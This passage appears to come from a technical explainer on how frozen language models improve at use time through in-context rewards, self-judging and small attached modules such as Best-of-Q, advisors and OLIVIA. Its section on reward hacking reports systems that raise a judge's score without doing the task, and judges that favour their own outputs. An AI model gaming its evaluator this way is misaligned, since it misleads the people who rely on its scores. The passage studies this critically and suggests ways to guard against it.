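*Tree search* scores partial solutions instead of complete attempts. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method by Yao and colleagues, the model proposes several next steps and scores how promising each resulting state is. Software then continues from the best states and drops the others. This saves computation when the scores are good, but a low score can make the software drop the only path to a solution. *AhaPro* (2026) cites research which found that, on mathematical problems, wrong rankings and wrongly discarded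 paths limited the benefit of more search.

Some systems also have the model simulate the environment. The model predicts the result of an action, chooses the next action from the predicted state, and continues until it can score the imagined outcome. The maintenance assistant could use this to compare two migration plans without touching the database. But errors accumulate over a chain of predictions, as they do over repeated summaries. The simulation also lacks any facts that are in neither the model's context nor its training. If the assistant simulated the change to ten-digit account numbers without having seen the maintainer's warning, the simulated customer system would probably accept the new numbers.

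### In-context reinforcement learning

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested whether a model can improve from raw scores alone, with no written advice. Their method has four steps:

1. Software builds a prompt from all earlier attempts and their rewards, the task description and a short instruction.
2. The model writes a new attempt.
3. A reward function scores the whole attempt or individual steps in it.
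4. Software adds the attempt and its rewards to the record and returns to step 1.

The attempt in round k is a draw from this policy:

aₖ ~ π_θ(a | task, a₁, r₁, …, aₖ₋₁, rₖ₋₁, instruction)

The weights θ are the same in every round, so any systematic improvement has to come from the growing record or the instruction. The instruction alternates by round between exploration (give a response completely different from every earlier one) and exploitation (give a response that will earn a higher reward). In a second version of the method, the model chooses between the two.

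Song and colleagues argue that a frozen model that improves in this way is doing *in-context reinforcement learning*. Earlier researchers had trained small networks on many related tasks, mostly in games and robotics, to produce this ability. Song and colleagues instead claim that ordinary language models already have it.

### One problem over several rounds

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. GPT-4.1 writes a solution in three steps. A separate call to GPT-4.1 then looks at the numbers left after each step and scores whether they can still make 24: 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible". Song and colleagues give this record for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13:

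| Round | First step | Second step | Third step | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7, leaving 7, 9 | 9 × 7 = 63 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 10 + 4 = 14, leaving 9, 13, 14 | 14 + 9 = 23, leaving 13, 23 | 23 + 13 = 36 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 9 + 10 = 19, leaving 4, 13, 19 | 19 − 13 = 6, leaving 4, 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3, 3, 0 |

All nine scores are correct, and they locate the mistakes. Round 3 went wrong only at the last step, so a fourth attempt could keep the first two steps and finish with 4 × 6 = 24. It could also return to the first step of round 1, since 6 × (13 − 9) is 24 as well. (This example only illustrates the method, because the paper's prompt also includes five solved problems and one of them uses the same four numbers.)

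Judging is much easier than solving in this game. A judge given 4 and 6 has only six possible results to check. A player starting with four numbers has 36 possible first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps, for a total of 3,888 sequences.

### What the 90% measures

Song and colleagues ran 100 problems for up to 50 rounds each:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| One long attempt with self-correction | 47% |
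| Reflexion | 44% |
| Self-Refine | 47% |
| Best-of-N | 49% |
| In-context reinforcement learning, model chooses the instruction | 84% |
| In-context reinforcement learning, alternating instructions | 90% |

The scores for the repeated methods are running maximums, so a problem counts as solved if any attempt so far was correct, even if the latest was wrong. GPT-4.1 supplied the rewards during the rounds, but an exact checker decided afterwards which problems had been solved. A user would need such a checker to pick out the correct attempts and get the full 90%. Checking answers this way is easy in the Game of 24 but not for most work.

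Best-of-N also had the exact checker, which the other methods didn't have during their rounds. Its 49% is therefore the share of problems that at least one independent attempt solved, so the comparison with 90% is fair. If every problem had a 6% chance of success on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. The much lower 49% suggests that GPT-4.1 kept failing in similar ways on about half the problems. A record of failed attempts can help the model avoid repeating them.

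This raises the possibility that variety alone produced the gain. Song and colleagues tested this by giving the model the exploration instruction without rewards, and it did significantly worse than with the full method. Performance also fell when they kept only the last three attempts, and when they set every reward to 0. They show these drops in graphs but don't give the numbers. The test with every reward set to 0 is hard to interpret, because a 0 beside a good step is false information, which could do more harm than giving no reward.

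The method did well on other tasks too. In a creative writing test, a model judge picked its passages over Reflexion's 59% of the time and over Self-Refine's 86% of the time. In ScienceWorld, a text-based science laboratory where the environment supplies the rewards, its best scores averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine and 74 for Reflexion. The advantage was less consistent for a model that already reasons at length. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode scored 80.0% with this method and 83.3% with Self-Refine.

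The model also rereads the whole record each round, so total reading grows with the square of the number of rounds. Over fifty attempts of 200 tokens each, it rereads about 245,000 tokens. If the maintenance assistant's attempts took 20,000 tokens each, the total would be 24.5 million, and the final prompt would nearly fill a million-token window.

### Abstracts the model had not seen

A model might also improve by searching through what it learned in training, with little help from the scores. To rule this out, Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini on 30 research papers that appeared after its training data ended. They gave it each title and asked it to reproduce the abstract. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the attempt.

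After 200 rounds, in-context reinforcement learning reached a recall of 0.59, compared with 0.46 for Reflexion, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts. This is good evidence that the scores affected the attempts, although longer abstracts could account for some of the gain because recall doesn't penalise extra words.

In this test, software calculated an external reward from the hidden abstract, so each score contained a little information about the missing text. A judge model that had not seen the abstract could not have supplied that information. The result therefore does not show that a model can learn new facts from its own scores.

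### False rewards

If models learn from rewards in their context, false rewards should mislead them. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and on ScienceWorld, mainly with Qwen3.5-9B. They compared four versions of the record of attempts: one with true rewards, one with rewards flipped so that the worst attempt appeared to be the best, one with random rewards and one with no rewards.

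All four versions did better than sampling without a record, and their improvement curves were almost the same. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the Python problems but clearly beat having no record. The average differences between true rewards and random or absent ones were below 4% of each benchmark's score range. However, each test had only 40 tasks. On HumanEval+, the confidence interval for the benefit of true rewards over none ran from −5.6 to +13 percentage points, so a useful effect is still possible.

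In those tests the model's attempts could differ between versions, so Kwon and colleagues also ran a test with the same five attempts in every version. It covered 360 problem-model pairs across six models. In 213 pairs, the record brought no improvement. In 133 it helped, but true rewards did no better than flipped or random ones. Only 14 pairs (3.9%) were *reward-sensitive*, meaning that true rewards did better than both.

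The 14 pairs are weaker evidence than they seem. If rewards had no effect and ties were rare, true rewards would come out on top by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. The lower count of 14 suggests many ties, which the study counts as evidence against an effect of reward. When the record grew over time, up to half of the improvement on MBPP+ was reward-sensitive.

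The study's clearest finding is that models copy attempts placed in their context. With only the problem in its context, Qwen3.5-9B produced a program matching one of ten stored attempts 16.3% of the time. Adding the ten attempts without rewards raised this to 34.3%. Labelling every attempt a failure only lowered the rate to about 27%, and an instruction to try something different left it at 30%.

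Rewards changed copying in the expected direction, but only slightly. The model reproduced the worst attempt 0.7% of the time without a record, 3.1% with a record of the attempts alone and 2.5% when the record included their true rewards. The order of the attempts mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

### Why the two studies disagree

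Both studies found that the model processes the rewards. Song and colleagues found that 29% of the attention heads they tested in Qwen3-32B responded to the reward labels, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The disagreement is about how much this improves the next attempt. Several differences between the studies could matter:

- **Models.** Song and colleagues tested their false-reward condition on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Kwon and colleagues mostly used a model with 9 billion weights and tested none known to have more than 100 billion.
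- **Rewards.** The Game of 24 rewards point to the step that failed. A Python program gets one number, the share of tests it passed, which doesn't identify the faulty line.
- **Records.** Song and colleagues kept as many attempts as the context allowed and found that a record of three did worse. Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten on the Python problems.
- **Instructions.** The first team told the model when to explore and when to seek a higher reward. The second team's Python prompt only said that earlier attempts and their success rates followed.
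- **Measures.** A running maximum gives credit for trying many different things, while the average score of the current attempt does not.

The tasks alone cannot explain the disagreement, because both teams used ScienceWorld. Song and colleagues showed a reward after each action, whereas Kwon and colleagues' prompt gave a total for each earlier episode and asked for one action with no explanation, so the model had no room to reason about the record. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers with words such as "failure" and "success", flipping the rewards did more harm. The form of the reward therefore seems to matter, and a stronger model with room to reason may well make better use of it.

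Older studies also found that results depended on the prompt. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested models on simple choices between options with uncertain payoffs. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it was given a hint to explore, a summary of average rewards and a chance to reason before choosing. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models could use reward histories to choose well in small problems but did worse in moderately large ones.

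A decisive experiment would repeat the Game of 24 with GPT-4.1, the full record and the alternating instructions, but randomly shuffle the rewards among the steps. The model would get the same amount of text and the same range of scores, but the scores would no longer match the steps. If shuffled rewards still gave about 90%, the gain would come from the attempts and instructions. If performance fell to the level of exploration without rewards, Song and colleagues would be right that the rewards guide the improvement. Running the experiment again with one total reward per attempt would show whether rewards for individual steps matter, and repeating it with Qwen3.5-9B would test the effect of the model.

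### Raw attempts and written lessons

Showing a model its past attempts often helps, whatever the role of rewards. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments, one of them a code repository, and kept its earlier attempts and their real outcomes in its context. Average success on new tasks rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent looked up less about the environment because it could reuse what it had found in earlier attempts, but it also often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. A maintenance assistant that works this way might open the right file at once and then fail to run the tests.

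Comparisons between raw records and written lessons have given mixed results. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 20 invented text games with strange hidden rules, so that they can't rely on games they knew from training. In one game, players get promoted for stealing a colleague's lunch, not for working hard. With Kimi K3, complete records averaged 48.0, compared with 40.4 for Reflexion's written lessons and 31.9 with no memory between games. With Claude Opus 5, complete records and Reflexion were about equal, at 48.2 and 48.8.

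A complete record of past attempts keeps evidence that a summarized lesson can lose. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, another method, EvoTest, responded to one failed combination by adding a rule against many similar ones, including one that would have worked. However, complete records also encourage the copying that Kwon and colleagues found. When they replaced raw attempts with Reflexion-style summaries, the rate at which the model's programs matched stored ones fell to about 12%, below the 16.3% for a model with no record.

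### Whether judging is easier than producing

A model can only learn from its own scores if it recognises good work more reliably than it produces it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this difference the *generation-verification gap* and distinguishes computational, factual and aesthetic forms.

The premise holds best for computational problems whose answers are easy to check. In SAT, the task is to set variables to true or false so that every part of a logical formula is true. Finding such a setting can be hard, but checking one only takes a pass through the formula. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their answers without outside feedback. On SAT, this removed about 66% of errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

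It helped much less on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the review turned 8.5% of all answers from right to wrong, and only 2.5% were right both times. Because the model discarded more than three quarters of its correct answers while finding some new ones, it seems to have been guessing again rather than judging its answers reliably.

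For facts, the gap depends on training. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one as correct. A judge with this problem might approve a patch that uses a function's old name as readily as one that uses the new one.

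Aesthetic judgements have no exact check, so a judge can mistake a convincing answer for a good one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found this problem in judges that have no correct answer to compare with. Models trained against these judges produced errors that also fooled judges from other model families, so switching to another company's model does not fully solve the problem.

Self-scoring is also harder than these comparisons suggest. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Most of a model's mistakes are like "London", because it produced them as plausible answers. Suppose 10% of the assistant's patches are correct, and its judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, it would approve 9 correct and 18 wrong, so two thirds of the approved patches would be wrong.

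### Bias towards one's own work

Models can also be more lenient with their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge whether programs passed specific tests, then ran the tests to check their verdicts. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failing program of its own as one from an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and one large Qwen model showed no significant bias. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its errors were rare, but a system that searches for high scores could still find them. Combining several judges' verdicts reduced the bias in a related test but did not remove it.

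A model's high scores for its own work can also be deserved. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with independent reference judgements before calling the difference a bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by asking ten models to judge sets of story constraints instead of text. The models no longer favoured their own sets when authorship was hidden, but they gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Hiding authorship is a simple precaution, but it can't help with mistakes that a model makes both as author and as judge.

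### Learning to please the judge

A loop that keeps raising its score will eventually find mistakes in the judge's scoring, which can lead to *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is best known from training, but *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes it happening during use, when one model both writes and judges the answers. The model's weights never change, but its context fills with attempts that scored well.

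The more attempts a system makes, the more likely it is to produce a flawed patch that the judge scores highly. If one patch in 1,000 is like this, 50 attempts have about a 5% chance of producing at least one, and 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. Choosing the highest-scoring patch then favours the flawed one over ordinary good ones.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a commercial system that automatically revised the instructions for a defect-finding model. A judge checked whether the model's explanations matched the expected reasoning. After one revision told the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change.

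*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which first reported the case, adds that the judge had seemed reliable, agreeing with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories that the developers used to adjust it. On the full set of 54 repositories, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

Real measurements can have the same problem if they cover only part of the task. In an early version of *SpecBench* (2026), agents repeatedly revised programs to improve a performance measure that was easy to compute. After 10 steps, 26.4% of the optimisations had raised the measure without improving performance on the real task. The share rose to 57.8% after 100 steps.

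Wahi recommends keeping evidence of quality that is independent of the score the system is optimizing. For the maintenance assistant, that could mean using a model's ratings to choose among draft patches, then running the six-hour test suite on the highest-rated one. If the assistant retries after a failure with the test results in its context, those tests also become part of the score, so the team would need to keep some tests whose results the assistant never sees.

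## Reinforcement learning modules attached to a frozen model

Developers can record the outcomes of real attempts and train a separate component on them, which can give better-grounded scores than the language model's own. This is useful when retraining the model would cost too much, or when customers cannot change its weights because the company offers it only through an API.

Training changes the weights φ of this *attached module* but not the weights θ of the language model. The module is usually much smaller than the model. For the maintenance assistant, a team could record the steps of several thousand past bug fixes, note which fixes passed the tests, and train a module to score new steps.

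### Where a module can act

| Place | What the module does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Scores several actions that the model proposes, so that the software can run the best one | The proposed actions |
| Advice | Writes text that the harness adds to the context C | Ordinary text input and output |
| Harness control | Chooses the next operation, such as searching, drafting or checking | Control of the harness |
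| Action scoring | Replaces the model's last calculation, which turns its internal state into a choice | Access to the model's internal numbers |

Two early systems, SayCan and Cicero, date from 2022. SayCan, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), controlled a kitchen robot. A language model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be for an instruction, and a value function trained by reinforcement learning estimated the chance that the skill would succeed in the current surroundings. The software multiplied the two numbers and ran the skill with the highest product. "Pick up the sponge" therefore scored low when no sponge was in view. Human raters accepted 84% of SayCan's plans for 101 instructions, compared with 67% when the software used the language model's scores alone. Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate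 before they all move at once. A planning module trained with reinforcement learning chose the moves, and a language model that Meta had already trained on human games wrote messages to fit the plan.

A *trained verifier* ranks complete answers instead of single actions. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built one in 2021 for school mathematics. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier, trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. An agent often has to compare actions before taking one, because it can't send an email or delete a file 100 times and keep the best result.

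### Best-of-Q: choosing among three actions

Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026), in *Best-of-Q*, built a ranking module for agents that use websites. Each step works as follows:

1. A frozen model that accepts images as well as text receives the task, the history and a screenshot. It proposes three actions, such as clicking a link or typing in a search box, with a reason for each.
2. Another frozen model, with 3 billion weights, converts the situation, the task and each action into embeddings.
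3. A network with about 11 million weights uses the embeddings to estimate each action's value, Q.
4. The software runs the action with the highest Q.

Training changes only the small network. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so Q estimates the probability that an action leads to success, discounted slightly for delay.

Training the network requires examples of both good and bad choices, so in the first round of data collection the software took the model's first proposal half the time and picked randomly among the others the rest of the time. Biré and colleagues then trained the network, used it to collect better attempts, and trained again on the larger collection. After several cycles they had about 300,000 steps.

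### The two losses

A simple way to learn Q is to set the value of an action to its reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The trouble is that "the best action available" may be one that nobody tried. The network has no data on such an action and could greatly overestimate it. *Implicit Q-Learning*, a 2021 method, avoids this by using only recorded actions. It trains Q together with a second network, V, which estimates the value of a situation. Training reduces two *losses*, which measure the networks' errors:

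L_V = average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

L_Q = average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))²

Here s is a recorded situation, a is the action taken in it, r is the reward and s′ is the next situation.

In the first loss, u is the recorded action's Q value minus V's estimate for that situation. The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 if the action was worse than the estimate and 0 if it was better. For GPT-4.1, Biré and colleagues set τ to 0.8, which weights errors by 0.8 for better actions and 0.2 for worse ones. This moves V towards the value of the better actions. For example, if two actions are equally common in a situation and have Q values of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, but V settles at 0.74 because the weighted errors are equal there: 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.74) = 0.2 × (0.74 − 0.1).

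The second loss moves Q towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. If an action earns no immediate reward but leads to the situation above, its target is 0.99 × 0.74, or about 0.73. Over many updates, the value of a final success spreads back to the steps that led to it. The network can also learn from failed attempts, since a failed attempt may reach a situation from which another attempt succeeded.

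A higher τ brings V closer to the value of the best recorded action but makes it more sensitive to lucky results. For the two Qwen models, whose data contained more failures, τ = 0.8 made the network overconfident, so the team lowered τ to 0.7.

### Results and limits on the web

Biré and colleagues tested the system on WebVoyager, a set of 590 tasks on live websites:

| Model that proposes actions | One proposal | Random choice among three | Best-of-Q |
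|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |

The random-choice results show that asking for three actions was not enough to produce the gains. But a selector can work without extra training. When GPT-4.1 chose among the 7B model's proposals, the agent succeeded on 54.3% of tasks, nearly as many as with Best-of-Q. The trained network's clearest advantage over GPT-4.1 is that it costs less to run.

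The training attempts also appear to come from the benchmark's own tasks, which could inflate the scores. A smaller experiment addresses this with Google Flights tasks, on which the 7B model scored 26.2% alone, 48.3% with a network trained on that site, and 42.7% with a network trained only on three other travel sites. The margins of error are about 6 points, but much of the gain seems to carry over to similar websites.

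A trained network works less well with other language models. One trained on GPT-4.1's attempts raised the 7B model's score to only 43.1% and barely helped the 72B model. A team that switches to a new language model may therefore have to collect data and train the network again.

A selector also can't choose an action that the model never proposed. Biré and colleagues studied a flight search that the 7B agent consistently failed, using a successful GPT-4.1 attempt as the reference. The reference action was missing from the three proposals in 50.3% of steps. It was among them in the rest, where the selector chose it in 13.6% of all steps and rejected it in 36.2%. The selector therefore picked the reference action only about 27% of the time when it was available, slightly less often than random choice among three. The reference attempt may not be the only valid route, but the selector, as well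 as the proposals, was clearly a problem on this task.

Asking for more proposals did not help, partly because the extra ones were often fillers such as refreshing the page. With eight proposals, the success rate was 54.5%. If all the maintenance assistant's proposed patches add a tenth digit to the account numbers, a ranking module can only choose among wrong patches.

### Advisor Models: learning what to tell the model

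Advice can lead a model to an action it would not have proposed itself. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write advice for larger models that were accessible only through an API. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same task, the larger model attempts the task with each one, and software scores the results. Training makes the advisor more likely to write the kind of advice that led to above-average scores.

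To limit costs, they trained each advisor with a cheap model and then used it, unchanged, with a stronger one:

| Task and measure | Model used in training, without and with the trained advisor | Stronger model, without and with the same advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax (correct answers) | GPT-4.1 mini: 64.8% → 76.8% | GPT-5.2: 67.2% → 85.6% |
| Translation from Kalamang (similarity to a reference, out of 100) | GPT-4o mini: 33.1 → 45.8 | GPT-5: 46.2 → 47.8 |
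| Software issues (average steps, fewer is better) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 19.1 → 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro: 31.7 → 26.3 |

In the tax task, the larger model calculates a person's tax from the filing instructions, a weaker advisor model comments on the answer, and the larger model revises it. The untrained advisor's comments lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. The advisor's comments were harmful until it had learned which ones lead to correct answers. The test set has only 25 tax returns, so GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points is between four and five returns.

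The Kalamang language has very few speakers and little written material. The advisor helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but GPT-5 was already close to the human score of 51.6 and gained only 1.6 points.

The software task uses issues from one Python library. An unresolved issue earns a reward of 0, and a resolved one earns more if the agent needed fewer steps:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40

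A fix in 20 steps gets a reward of 0.75, and one in 10 steps gets 0.875. With an untrained advisor, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell to 13.7 steps, but the share of issues it resolved also fell, from 61.2% to 52.6%. With the trained advisor, the share stayed at 61.2% and the average was 14.4 steps. For one issue, the untrained advisor produced a general four-part plan, while the trained advisor's instruction was to search the codebase for the word "statistics". The paper's abstract attributes a 24.6% reduction in steps to Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the reduction for Gemini 3 Pro is 17%.

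Advisors can also learn preferences that nobody has written down. In one test, each of five users wanted reviews of a particular length, between 10 and 1,000 words, and the prompt gave only the user's name. With a trained advisor, GPT-4o mini's reviews scored 0.94 out of 1. Similarly, if a reviewer on the maintenance team keeps rejecting patches that lack tests, an advisor could use those rejections as a reward signal.

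An advisor helps only when it can supply something the main model lacks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a trained advisor brought GPT-4o mini no significant gain. Training the main model directly works better when its weights are available. On Kalamang, direct reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 31.2 to 42.4, while a trained advisor raised it to 39.0. When Asawa and colleagues let strong models decide when to request advice, the models rarely did, so the harness has to insert it.

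### Learning to control the harness

A module can also decide how the work proceeds and leave the content to the model. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, trained a controller that picks one of seven operations at each step: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise or submit. It learns from recorded attempts. The training method compares each attempt's final score G with the average for the same task and gives all the choices in that attempt the weight

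w = exp((G − average G)/β)

The controller then learns to imitate the recorded choices, giving more influence to those with higher weights. If two attempts at a task score 0.8 and 0.4 and β is 0.2, the weights are 2.72 and 0.37, so choices from the better attempt count about seven times as much. Comparing attempts within each task prevents easy tasks from dominating the training. However, the controller can't learn a strategy that appears in none of the recorded attempts.

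The controller raised the average score by 18.2 points on a customer-service test, 13.2 on a database test and 10.0 on coding. In the other five settings, the change was between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Each setting had only 20 test tasks. The same scoring rules determined both the training rewards and the final results, so the controller may have learned quirks of the scoring.

This is a particular concern for coding. The original score was already near its maximum, so Yi and Song switched to a score that also gives credit for testing and checking. The controller checked its work before submitting in 17.8% of coding runs, while the original harness never did. Part of the 10-point gain may therefore be credit for the checks themselves. However, a harness that had to check before every submission gained nothing, so the timing of checks or other choices probably mattered too.

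*A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, 2026) tested controllers that start without data and learn during use, which mostly did badly. The harness had six settings, such as prompt style and planning method, with three options each, giving 729 combinations. On tool-use tasks with Claude Haiku, two learning controllers succeeded 60% and 62% of the time. Random choice scored 64%, and one fixed prompt with well-chosen examples scored 96%. With 300 tasks to learn from instead of at most 60, the controllers still reached only 61–65%.

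Some controllers did beat the fixed prompt. On the same tasks with a small Qwen model, one scored 68% and the fixed prompt 56%. On coding with Haiku, another scored 95% and the fixed prompt 88%, but random choice scored 94%, so learning added little. Paul recommends starting with a good fixed prompt and adding a controller later.

Another approach is to train a separate model to rewrite the harness's code. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Harness-R1, which rewards the editing model according to how a frozen agent performs afterwards. Edits can also break things that worked. In another study the paper cites, the original harness averaged 65.8% across five domains. Always adopting the winning edit reduced this to 56.1%, while adopting edits only after weighing their gains against new failures gave 66.5%, hardly better than the original.

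### OLIVIA: replacing the last scoring step

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OLIVIA*, attach the module inside the language model's final step. Just before a model chooses a tool, its last layer holds a list of numbers, u, that represents the situation. The model normally multiplies u by a fixed list of weights for each tool and favours the tool with the highest result. OLIVIA replaces the fixed lists with adjustable ones, φₐ for tool a, and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

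score(a) = φₐ·u + α√(uᵀAₐ⁻¹u)

Aₐ summarises the situations in which the agent has used tool a. The square root is large when the agent has rarely used the tool in situations like the current one, and α scales the bonus. Without the bonus, the agent might settle on an adequate tool and never discover a better one.

After each choice, the agent gets a reward r of 1 or 0 and updates three quantities:

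Aₐ ← Aₐ + uuᵀ, bₐ ← bₐ + ru, φₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ

For example, suppose u is a single number, with u = 1, A = 1, b = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The tool's estimated reward is 0.5 and its bonus is 0.5, for a score of 1.0. After a failure, A becomes 2, the estimate falls to 0.25 and the bonus falls to 0.35, so the new score is 0.60. After a success, the estimate would instead have risen to 0.75 and the score to 1.10.

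Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA on four sets of tool-choice tasks with two small models. It did better than the same frozen agent without the module in all eight comparisons. With Qwen3-4B, for example, it raised F1 from 0.520 to 0.585 on ToolBench and from 0.272 to 0.366 on BFCL. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and unnecessary tools. A rival method that stored written lessons did slightly better than OLIVIA in one comparison, 0.211 to 0.205.

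OLIVIA continues to learn while people use the agent, and what it learns stays in φ after the context is gone. The other modules here that improved results have fixed weights once training ends, so OLIVIA comes closer to retaining feedback. However, its rewards came from a list of the correct tools for every task, which the maintenance assistant would not have. The assistant's feedback usually arrives many steps later, when the tests finish. In a simulation, OLIVIA made the best choice 98% of the time with a reward after every step, but only 36% with a single reward at the end.

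### Values that a model encodes but does not use

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for how such a small module can improve a model with billions of weights. A model's internal numbers can contain information about which action is better even when the model chooses a worse one. They call this *value-policy dissociation*.

The researchers studied three open models in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a 5 × 5 map with obstacles, some of which it has not yet seen. In WebShop, it looks for a product that fits a description. For each environment, the researchers trained a *probe*, a linear formula that predicts from the model's internal numbers which action has the higher value. They compared the probe's prediction with the action the model chose.

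In Grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34–58% of situations, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. In WebShop, the probe alone was right in 40–44% of situations and the model alone in 8–13%.

The probes learned from correct answers and may combine information that the models never combine when choosing an action. These results therefore don't prove that the models calculate values without using them, so Luo and colleagues also changed the models' internal numbers during a task. Pushing the numbers in the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect. A different change, learned from how the numbers shift when action values differ, worked better. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's success in Grid from 14% to 30%, and Qwen2.5-32B's average reward in WebShop from 0.358 to 0.452. The Grid system also replaced moves into known obstacles, which may account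 for part of the gain there.

If a frozen model's internal representations already contain useful information, a small layer only has to learn how to turn it into a choice. This explanation fits OLIVIA well and Best-of-Q fairly well, since Best-of-Q's network also reads such representations. It fits the Kalamang advisor less well, because the advisor probably supplied knowledge that GPT-4o mini lacked.

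### Whether stronger models need modules

Stronger base models gained fewer points from Best-of-Q, but they also had fewer failures to fix. The gain was 16.9 points for the 7B model, 7.5 for the 72B model and 6.4 for GPT-4.1. Measured by the share of failures eliminated, Best-of-Q helped GPT-4.1 most, at about 36%, compared with about 28% for the 7B model and 24% for the 72B model.

The advisors' gains show no single trend either. On translation, the gain nearly disappeared with a stronger model, while on tax it grew from 12.0 to 18.4 points. GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the translation advisor could offer, but GPT-5.2 was hardly better at the tax rules than GPT-4.1 mini. Better models will probably make modules less useful for common skills such as navigating websites. They will do less to replace a module that has learned one team's conventions, because those are not in any model's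 training data. The strongest models in these tests, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the gain for current models is unknown.

### A goal or a better choice

A trained module gives a system a lasting preference for some outcomes, because it favours actions that tend to earn rewards. But in Best-of-Q, the goal comes from the user's instruction, which is part of the network's input. The network estimates which of three actions will best serve that instruction. It has no record of unfinished work, so it would not remind the maintenance assistant of a forgotten database migration.

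Cicero came closer to having a goal of its own. Its planner pursued a good result over many turns of the game, and its language model wrote messages to support the plan. Diplomacy suits this arrangement because its fixed rules, known legal moves and clear result let the planner practise against copies of itself. A software team has no comparable way to simulate its users and customers.

A module's preferences can also become outdated. Suppose the team trained a ranking network on successful steps towards the first database library and then switched libraries on day fifteen. Even with the new instruction in its input, the network would still favour steps that used to earn rewards until the team collected new attempts and retrained it. A module like OLIVIA could adjust during the work, but only after enough of its choices had failed.

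## Reinforcement learning of the model itself before release

Rewards can also be used to change the language model's own weights, θ, instead of the weights φ of a separate module. Developers do this before release and then freeze them. The released model keeps the behaviors that earned rewards in training, such as rerunning a failed test after an edit, but later rewards have no effect on it.

Pretraining alone prepares a model poorly for long tasks because it teaches only imitation. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates this with an experiment by computer scientist Stephane Ross, who trained a network around 2009 to copy how he played a racing game. Ross rarely left the middle of the road, so the network had few examples of how to return to it. Once its car drifted, each mistake led to a less familiar situation, until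 the car went off the track. The article suggests that AutoGPT failed on long projects for a similar reason. Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own mistakes during training and rewards the attempts that succeed anyway.

### Checkable tasks and group comparisons

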